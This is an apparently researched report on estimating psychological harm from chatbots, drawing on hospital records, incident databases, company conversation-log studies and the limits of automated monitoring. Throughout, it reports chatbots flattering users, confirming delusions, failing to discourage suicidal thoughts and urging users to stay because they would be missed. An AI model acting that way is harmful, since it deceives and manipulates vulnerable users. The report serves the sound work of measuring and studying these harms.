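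Two of the researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with a chatbot having contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. They found 38 patients whose notes met this description, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

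The 38 patients make up 0.07 percent of those whose records the group searched, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search covered no brand except ChatGPT. Chatbots appear in the notes of only 0.23 percent of patients. If one patient in ten had used one, a made-up figure that may well be too low, the notes would record this for only about one user in 43. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but these records can't show how many other cases there are or whether they are milder versions of the same problems.

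An American search had a similar result. Bergson and colleagues, in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters judged that 28 had psychosis linked to using a chatbot and 17 had used chatbots with neutral effects. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence of chatbot use. Counting every patient with psychosis whose notes mention AI would have more than doubled the number of cases.

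The 28 cases were 0.013 percent of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The Danish figure for delusions alone is 0.020 percent. The two figures may be close only because psychiatrists in both places seldom write about chatbots. The Vanderbilt raters, whose rating system has not been clinically validated, thought that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64 percent of cases and had rarely set off new ones.

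Clinicians' impressions differ more than these numbers do. The Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, had read the news and expected a wave of such patients. But he says in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that emergency departments and clinics are seeing something very different. Both impressions can be right, because Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to about eight a year at a large medical centre, and a psychiatrist could easily go a year without meeting one.

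### What incident databases count

Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news. Contributors submit articles, legal filings and other sources to the AI Incident Database, and human editors turn them into entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to incidents.

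Database entries do not correspond one-to-one with cases. The OECD monitor groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a death that journalists return to months later can appear as several incidents. Both databases also contain entries that cover many people. *Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database, for example, is OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

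Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases by trying to count the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user who had sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individuals, three reported safety tests and three described broad patterns. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three incidents, involving four people, remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

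The categories in a database can also hide psychological harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of which came from the OECD monitor. They classed 409 of the 1,331 as psychological harm. One incident was the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They coded it by its outcome, as loss of life under physical harm, so it is not among the 409. A study of severity that used only the psychological category would miss the most severe outcome.

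The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates each incident's severity, seems to have the opposite gap. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) lists the tracker's ten dimensions of harm, which include physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm but not psychological harm. A suicide can presumably be rated as physical harm, but dependence or a delusion has no obvious place. Only 42 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents fall under human-computer interaction, the domain that covers overreliance on AI.

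Incident data do sometimes include slow harms. Addiction or compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm in Jiao and colleagues' data, with 79 incidents compared with 69 for self-harm, yet they warn that dependence is under-reported. Their collection covers all kinds of AI, including TikTok's recommendations, so many of the addiction incidents may not involve chatbots.

### Four people and four million conversations

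Because the databases had so few cases, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the number of inadequate responses from other data. They calculated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm in a given week, a share that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. They then multiplied the resulting number by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responded inadequately, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

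| Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for the US | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while the number of inadequate responses rose by a factor of about 1.7, so each conversation became less likely to include one. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they found a 58.6 percent chance of this pattern, a 31.6 percent chance that the data supported no clear trend, and a 9.8 percent chance that responses had become more dangerous per conversation.

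The weakest part of the estimate is the share of responses that fell short. It comes from tests in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which the company picked conversations especially likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and repeats the warning in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Applying these rates to everyone who mentions suicide therefore probably overstates the total. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, a ratio invented for illustration, the total for 2025 would be 400,000. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for their harm estimates being wrong by a factor of about two, which would not cover a tenfold error.

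The result also depends on which of OpenAI's difficult tests is used. The August version of GPT-5 failed in 23 percent of conversations about self-harm and suicide on the test with the figures closest to Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions. It failed in about 13 percent on another test, which looked for content about self-harm intent that breaks OpenAI's rules.

The estimated trend is more reliable than the total, because an exaggeration that stays the same in both years cancels out. Some evidence suggests that it did stay the same between August and October 2025. Failures on the hard test fell by 61 percent, from 23 to 9 percent, and OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65 percent in real traffic. But most of the estimated improvement comes from the earlier change from GPT-4o, for which Mengesha and colleagues assumed a 60 percent failure rate. Going from 60 to 8 percent would be a fall of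 87 percent, whereas clinicians who compared answers from GPT-4o and the October model on difficult conversations found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers. Chatbots probably did respond better in 2025, but perhaps by much less than estimated.

It is also unclear how many different people the 12 million represents. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is a share of weekly users, so a person who mentions suicide to a chatbot every week for a year is counted 52 times. If everyone counted did so, the 12 million would represent only about 230,000 people. The estimate also assumes that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users, and that the share was the same in early 2024 as in October 2025.

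An inadequate response is not in itself a harm, so dividing the four people in the OECD monitor by the four million conversations would not give the share of harms the monitor records. The comparison does show that news-based databases record almost no ordinary bad answers, even if the true number of such answers is far below four million.

### What case reports are good for

Drug regulators have worked with selective reports for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them, and regulators know that most side effects go unreported. These reports can still reveal unexpected dangers. In 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other doctors had too. A short letter could raise the alarm because the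 malformations were rare and distinctive.

Psychosis is less distinctive, since people also develop it without chatbots. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Then 25,000 users would have a first episode each year even if chatbots had no effect. Østergaard's patient is informative because his doctors found no drug use, physical illness or family history, and because his delusions grew through the conversations. One such case can make a causal link plausible and show how it might work, but this patient might have become manic that spring without ChatGPT.

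Collections of reports allow a better test. Drug-safety analysts compare the share of one product's reports that mention a particular problem with the share for other products. In an invented example, 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot (20 percent) mention delusions, compared with 30 of 600 reports about all the others (5 percent). Delusions are therefore mentioned four times as often in reports about the first chatbot. Analysts can use this method without knowing how many people use each product, and under-reporting cancels out if it affects all problems equally. They treat a high ratio as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

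Publicity can create a false signal. When newspapers run stories about delusions and ChatGPT, people who had never connected the two may report that combination, which raises the ratio without any change in risk. Doctors also respond to news. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish records increased over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who wrote the notes.

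Similar problems make it hard to tie harm to particular versions of a chatbot. In most of the 86 Human Line Project accounts that dated the start of the harm, it began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month. They also note that growing use could explain the pattern. The form for submitting accounts could explain it too, because it opened in August 2025 and was likely to attract people with recent experiences.

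At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after that date, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, according to the figures Mengesha and colleagues use. Most cases would therefore have appeared late in the period even if GPT-4o was no riskier than earlier models. The timing is weak evidence that sycophancy causes delusions, though it is a good reason to test whether it does.

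Frances and Ramos want regulators to treat chatbots much like drugs, with testing before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would help most with rare and severe outcomes, which case reports already capture best. Even a good reporting system would reveal little about mild harm, because few people report a slightly worse mood to a regulator.

### What companies must report by law

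Legal reporting duties could increase the share of cases that are recorded, but most current duties cover only harms near the top of the severity scale. According to Mengesha and colleagues, who reviewed the rules as of May 2026, the EU AI Act requires two groups to report "serious incidents": companies that provide or deploy AI systems the Act classes as high-risk (Article 73), and providers of general-purpose models that it regards as posing systemic risk (Article 55). A firm that builds a companion service on another company's model therefore has no duty under Article 55, and has one under Article 73 only if the service counts as high-risk.

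The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to a person's health. A suicide or a psychotic episode that led to hospitalization could qualify if someone established a link to the system. Lost sleep, low mood and most cases of dependence would not qualify. The reports go to different authorities, and no law requires anyone to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or a billion dollars of damage. Separate suicides would not reach that threshold, however many there were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither law requires companies to make their incident reports public.

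California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals measures signs of distress rather than harm, and it will rise if detection improves. New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but does not require them to report individual cases.

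None of these laws requires companies to report a user who becomes dependent, withdraws from friends or develops a delusion without needing hospital care. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that individual reports could measure harm this private and diffuse, and instead recommend surveys and data from chatbot companies.

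## What conversation logs show about mild and severe cases

Chatbot companies store users' conversations and can have a language model read millions of them and count those with particular signs of trouble. These counts don't depend on anyone noticing harm and reporting it, so they should capture mild cases much better than case reports do. But they cover only what users tell the chatbot, and the company decides how severe a case must be to count.

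### OpenAI's estimates for a single week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week. The headcounts below are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
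| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable. Because the signs are so rare, even a small change in method can change the estimates a lot.

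The shares of messages roughly indicate how much of a person's use involves the problem. If people with possible psychosis or mania write as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of it (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they write five times as many, about one in 35 does. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan in its share of messages but not in its share of users.

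OpenAI's estimates for suicide, psychosis or mania, and emotional attachment measure different problems, so they don't form a single scale of severity. Each also starts at a high threshold. Someone who tells ChatGPT that life feels hopeless is counted in the 0.15 percent only if they also give an explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's guidelines on psychosis and mania also describe milder signals, such as isolated delusions, but its published estimate covers only possible emergencies. Its guidelines on attachment cover signs that the attachment comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI gave no separate estimate for depression because it considered that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. The published estimates therefore don't show how common milder cases are.

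Other companies' announcements don't fill the gap. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a system that tells supervising parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Meta reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year, but these followed posts on Facebook and Instagram. A count of the new alerts would be hard to interpret because Meta's reviewers alert parents even when a teenager's intent is unclear.

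Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has published newer figures, but they measure how often Claude responded inadequately rather than how often users were harmed. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users and picked out those in which someone wanted personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The share was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality.

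### Comparison with the general population

The US rate of mental illness is a poor benchmark for judging whether OpenAI's percentages are high or low. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that 23.4 percent of US adults had a mental illness in the past year, which is more than 300 times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. But the US figure covers every mental illness, including mild ones, over a whole year, while OpenAI's covers possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania, in one week, among people who revealed them to ChatGPT.

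A fair comparison would use the same condition over the same period, and dividing a yearly rate by 52 does not give a reliable weekly rate. Suppose 1.5 percent of adults plan suicide in a given year. If each of them does so in only one week, about 0.03 percent of adults are planning suicide in any given week. If each does so in ten separate weeks, the weekly figure is about 0.3 percent. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is about five times the first figure and half the second, although both come from the same yearly rate.

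Psychosis raises the same difficulty. A person with a lasting illness may have symptoms in most weeks of the year, while someone else has a single episode that ends within a month. A yearly survey counts each of them once, but the person with the lasting illness is far more likely to be unwell in the week OpenAI measures.

Surveys also ask people directly, whereas ChatGPT users have to bring the subject up. If someone who is suicidal uses ChatGPT only for recipes, OpenAI counts them as a user but not as a person at risk, which lowers its rate. But people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and doesn't call their family, which would raise the rate.

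For these reasons, neither a higher nor a lower rate among users would show what the chatbot caused. A higher rate could mean that ChatGPT makes people suicidal or that suicidal people seek it out, and ChatGPT could be doing a lot of harm even if the rate were lower. Suppose the rate among its users would have been 0.14 percent without ChatGPT instead of 0.15. This invented difference is far too small to notice in a comparison with a national survey, but among 800 million users it would mean 80,000 additional people a week. ChatGPT could also be talking more people out of a plan than into one.

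### Four levels in 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measured severity distribution. The team, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured each conversation's disempowerment potential, meaning how far it could distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. They also measured four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

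To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models rather than people to read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as help with computer code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales.

On the reality distortion scale, a conversation is mild if Claude flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass, moderate if Claude validates a questionable belief, and severe if Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. On the attachment scale, a mild case is a user who enjoys a routine of chatting with Claude. A moderate case might be a user who says Claude understands them better than anyone, and a severe case might be a user who no longer knows who they are without Claude.

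Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level. They match the paper's numbers of moderate and severe conversations to within about 6 percent. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these rates.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild : moderate : severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 : 5 : 1 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 : 10 : 1 |
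| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 : 53 : 1 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 | 8 : 6 : 1 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 | 8 : 2 : 1 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 2,500 | 17 : 6 : 1 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,800 | 22 : 0.4 : 1 |

On six of the seven scales, the more severe levels have fewer conversations, as in Heinrich's triangle. But the number of mild conversations for each severe one ranges from 8 to 128, so no single ratio describes them. The ratio for value judgment distortion is very close to Heinrich's 29 minor injuries for each major one, but this is surely a coincidence.

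In the conversation logs, mild vulnerability is barely more common than moderate vulnerability. The mild level describes someone who is under minor or moderate stress but coping well, and far more than one user in 40 must have fitted that description in mid-December. Most of them would have had no reason to mention their stress while asking about a spreadsheet. Someone in the middle of a divorce or a breakdown is more likely to bring it up. Conversation logs therefore probably capture a larger share of severe cases than of mild ones, though the difference is much smaller than in news reports. The small model that did the first sorting also removed a larger share of mild cases than of severe ones, so on every scale, mild cases are probably more common relative to severe ones than the logs show.

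More conversations were rated severe than moderate for authority projection, but only 539 reached either level. The severe ones include users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which is easy to recognise. Moderate cases may be harder to spot, because the user regularly places Claude's judgment above their own but doesn't submit so openly. Some of the 539 were misclassified because the user was the one playing the master.

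### What the levels measure

Sharma and colleagues rate how severe a conversation is, which may not match how severe its outcome is. In one example from their instructions to the model, a patient with stage 3 cancer decides to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C, and the chatbot repeatedly approves. This counts as moderate, although the patient could die. An example that counts as severe is a believer in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a global ring of child abusers, who receives more than 50 messages of encouragement but might do nothing except hold a false opinion.

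The instructions tell the model to give a higher rating when more is at stake, but also to consider how often the problem occurs, how confidently the chatbot expresses itself and whether the user pushes back. Each rating therefore combines how serious the consequences could be with how strongly the chatbot influences the user. So the ratio of 22 mild conversations to one severe one doesn't mean that 22 people lose sleep for each person in hospital.

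Roughly one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent danger to the user's safety. In many of these, the user described bereavement, abuse, debt or illness, often several at once. These are signs of distress, and most of the causes lay outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 would show severe vulnerability and 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

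### Evidence that distortion happened

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that it had occurred. For beliefs, the evidence was that a user adopted a false idea and acted on it. For actions, it was usually that the user expressed regret. Users sent a partner, relative or former partner messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said the words weren't really theirs.

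| What Claude might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Evidence of actual distortion | Potential cases per actual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.48% | 0.048% | 10 |
| Actions | 0.88% | 0.018% | 49 |
| Value judgments | 0.53% | None found | n/a |

Conversations that could distort a user's actions were nearly twice as common as those that could distort beliefs, but evidence of distorted actions was less than half as common as evidence of distorted beliefs. A company that set its priorities by counting conversations with the potential for distortion would have put actions first, although the evidence of actual effects points towards beliefs.

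Part of this difference may come from what users tell Claude. People who accept a false belief often say so in the same conversation, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes. People who regret sending a former partner a message Claude wrote may never return to that conversation, and those who have lost touch with their own values may not realise it for years. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates of actual distortion lower bounds.

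Even these cases don't establish that Claude caused harm. In most conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, users sought confirmation and built on it when they got it, so some would probably have held the same beliefs without Claude. The consequences ranged from a cancelled subscription to financial loss, a broken relationship or legal trouble. Sharma and colleagues don't count how many people suffered each, and a conversation log would rarely include a hospital admission or a death.

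The ratio of potential to actual distortion also varies by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 percent in each of health and society and culture, and under 1 percent in software development. Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the first three topics and adds rates of actual distortion. By those figures, there were about 17 potential cases for each actual one in relationships and 16 in health, but fewer than 10 in society and culture, which probably includes many conversations about conspiracy theories.

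About 40 percent of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the potential for distortion is very low. A companion service has few such conversations, so its overall rate would probably be much higher even if each personal conversation were as risky as one with Claude. The rates may not hold over time for Claude either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the conversations changed or whether different users started giving ratings.

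### From conversations to people

A severity distribution counts people, but Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and the same number of conversations can fit very different distributions. In an invented example, 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, and 1 percent of all the conversations, or 1,000, show emotional dependence. Every user could have one of these conversations, or 20 users could have 50 each and the other 980 none. If having one dependent conversation counts as a mild case and having 50 counts as a severe one, the first scenario has 1,000 mild cases and no severe ones, while the second has 20 severe cases and no mild ones.

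Real use looks more like the second version, judging by *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The team ran 25 automatic classifiers for emotional content on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading the text. Five of the classifiers cover the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 cover details, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name.

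The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. They counted anyone who was among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on any day as a "power user" and followed them from then on. About 6,000 of these power users held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. For each of those 6,000, the researchers calculated the share of conversations that triggered each classifier, then ranked the users by that share from lowest to highest.

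For most classifiers, the majority of these power users had almost no flagged conversations, often fewer than 1 percent. The rate climbed only among the tenth of users with the highest rates, and it passed 50 percent for a small number of them. Phang and colleagues conclude that a few users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use, but they don't calculate that share.

These were all exceptionally heavy users. Power users triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen users of the same feature did, and they triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 conversations, voice conversations also triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. Emotional use is therefore probably even more concentrated among ChatGPT users as a whole. Phang and colleagues warn that any effect on such a small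 group could disappear in a platform-wide average.

A person who calls ChatGPT a friend in half of their conversations may be lonely and getting worse, or may simply enjoy talking that way, so concentrated use doesn't necessarily mean concentrated harm. Among about 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, so the classifiers did detect something users recognised in themselves. But the survey included no clinical measure of harm.

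The same data provide weak evidence about whether light emotional use grows into heavy use. For every power user with at least 14 days of activity, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or fell, and a small group rose. If mild cases regularly became severe within three months, more lines should have risen. The evidence is weak because the team began following people only once they were already using ChatGPT heavily, when much of the growth may have been over.

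### How much depends on where the lines fall

The ratios of mild to severe conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data depend heavily on what counts as severe. The table below compares the original ratios with those after merging the moderate and severe levels.

| Scale | Mild conversations per severe one | Mild conversations per moderate or severe one |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 22 | 3.4 |
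| Value judgment distortion potential | 30 | 2.7 |
| Action distortion potential | 128 | 2.4 |
| Vulnerability | 8 | 1.2 |
| Attachment | 8 | 2.4 |
| Reliance and dependency | 17 | 2.5 |
| Authority projection | 22 | 15 |

Excluding authority projection, the ratios ranged from 8 to 128 before the merger and from 1.2 to 3.4 after it. Of the three kinds of distortion, action distortion went from having by far the most mild conversations per severe one to having the fewest.

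The definitions explain much of this. To reach the severe level for actions, a user must hand over many decisions in different areas of life, which seldom happens within one conversation. But Claude can reach the severe level for beliefs by confirming a single sufficiently dangerous delusion. The figure of 128 may therefore reflect the scale's wording more than how people come to harm.

The ratios also depend on where the mild level begins. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by letting the model answer "none". If they had required it to choose at least "mild", all 110,233 conversations it rated would have counted, and there would have been about 90 mild cases of reality distortion for each severe one, instead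 of 22.

The logs loosely support the descriptive half of Heinrich's claim, since milder signs are more common on nearly every scale. This is not very surprising, because people who write a severity scale usually reserve its top level for extreme cases. But the logs don't provide a ratio for calculating the number of mild cases from the number of severe ones.

Such a calculation could be far off for emotional attachment. OpenAI counted it in 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people. In the Claude data, attachment appears in 0.08 percent of conversations if only severe cases count, 0.28 percent if moderate cases are added and 0.94 percent if mild ones are included too. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these thresholds is closest to its own. If OpenAI counted only severe cases, the Claude ratio would imply 9.6 million mildly attached ChatGPT users; if it also counted moderate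 cases, the ratio would imply about 2.8 million. Both estimates also assume that people are distributed across severity levels in the same way as conversations, which is unlikely given the concentration that Phang and colleagues found.

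## What automated monitoring of conversations misses

OpenAI and Anthropic used automated systems to produce their published rates, because no team of people could read millions of conversations. The company first defines the signs to look for. Software then screens out conversations that seem irrelevant, rates the rest and counts the results. The company or the chatbot may then act on those results. Each step can lose real cases or add false ones.

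### Deciding what to look for

Automated monitoring detects only the problems that someone has defined for it. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 on 15 August 2025, its standard tests did not cover how the model handled emotional dependence or signs of delusion, psychosis and mania, so they could not have revealed its weakness in these areas. OpenAI later wrote tests for them, using deliberately difficult conversations, and ran them on the August model. It reported that the model gave acceptable answers in 51 percent of the conversations about dependence and 27 percent of those about mental health, compared with 98 and 93 percent for the October model.

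Researchers deliberately exclude some harms from what they measure. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values, so they might not count a student who can no longer write an essay alone. They also screen out conversations in which the user has malicious intent, which could exclude someone with a delusion who is planning to confront an imagined persecutor.

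In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft doubt that anyone can detect harm from text, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may take many conversations to develop. They therefore look for eight risky behaviours that a detector can recognise in a single chatbot reply, such as claiming to have emotions, asking a user to stay because the chatbot would miss them, and presenting itself as better than human company. Calmly confirming a false belief is not on the list, unless the chatbot also promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence.

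### Screening and the arithmetic of rare events

Screening conversations with a small model saves money but misses some cases. Sharma and colleagues tested their screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. It removed 78 percent of them, including 12 percent of those in which the larger model found a moderate or severe problem. In the main study, it removed 93 percent of conversations, so it may have missed a different share of problems there. The test also can't detect cases that both models missed.

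False flags are a bigger problem when the sign is rare. Suppose 0.07 percent of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI estimated for a single week, and a system detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Out of every 100,000 users, the system would correctly flag 63 and wrongly flag about 100.

| Illustrative group | Users | Flagged users |
|---|---|---|
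| Signs of psychosis or mania | 700 | 630 |
| No such signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The system wrongly flags only one in a thousand unaffected users, but 39 percent of its flags are correct (630 ÷ 1,629). The share of users flagged is 0.16 percent, more than twice the true rate. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't give either error rate for its own system, so outsiders can't judge whether its estimate of 0.07 percent is too high or too low.

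A company that knows its error rates can correct the apparent rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which amounts to:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, (0.1629% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.07 percent. But if the company believed its false-flag rate was 0.15 percent, it would calculate a true rate of 0.014 percent. If it believed the false-flag rate was 0.05 percent, it would calculate 0.13 percent. People would have to check many thousands of conversations to tell these false-flag rates apart, because 1,000 unaffected users produce only about one false flag. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm in pregnancy, warns that corrected counts become meaningless at a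 rate near one in a thousand unless false flags are almost absent.

A very low rate of flags isn't reassuring either. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an AI judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It flagged no failures in one set of conversations, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how many there were.

### How rating errors reshape a severity distribution

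When monitoring software mistakes mild cases for moderate ones, the errors matter a great deal for estimating how common each severity level is, but not much for counting how many conversations involve any harm.

Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. Of the model's 350 ratings, 74 percent matched the person's exactly, about 22 percent were one level higher or lower, and fewer than 4 percent differed by more.

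The invented example below shows the effect such errors can have. In each of the last two columns, a model misrates a fifth of the harmful conversations by exactly one level wherever the scale allows it.

| Illustrative level | True number | A fifth rated too high | A fifth rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |
| Moderate | 200 | 360 | 164 |
| Severe | 20 | 60 | 16 |
| Any harm | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,020 |
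| Mild cases per severe case | 50 | 13 | 53 |

The model that rates too high gets the total right but triples the number of severe cases, because it rates a fifth of the moderate cases as severe, adding 40 to the true 20. Rating too high distorts the ratio more than rating too low because there are many more moderate cases than severe ones.

In the Claude data, there were about 53 moderate conversations for each severe one on the action distortion scale. If the model had wrongly rated 2 percent of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors could account for every severe rating. Action distortion was also one of the harder scales on which to match the human rater. Sharma and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether the model tended to rate too high or too low. They also deliberately included extra severe cases in their test set, so the model's error rates there may not apply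 to ordinary conversations. They warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

Experts also disagree, so matching one person's judgments more closely wouldn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's answers were acceptable agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of cases.

How many replies get flagged also depends on the software. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 6,237 chatbot replies from conversations linked to delusions, and the share with at least one flag ranged from 14.9 to 37.8 percent. Their best detector uses one model to pick out candidates and a larger one to confirm them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86 percent of its flags were correct and it found 76 percent of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

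Conversations with companion chatbots are particularly hard to rate. Used alone on conversations from the companion service Replika, the large model flagged 27 percent of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of these replies contained role-play stage directions, such as a description of a hug. Akpinar and colleagues couldn't say whether the model had correctly identified real claims or mistaken fiction for them.

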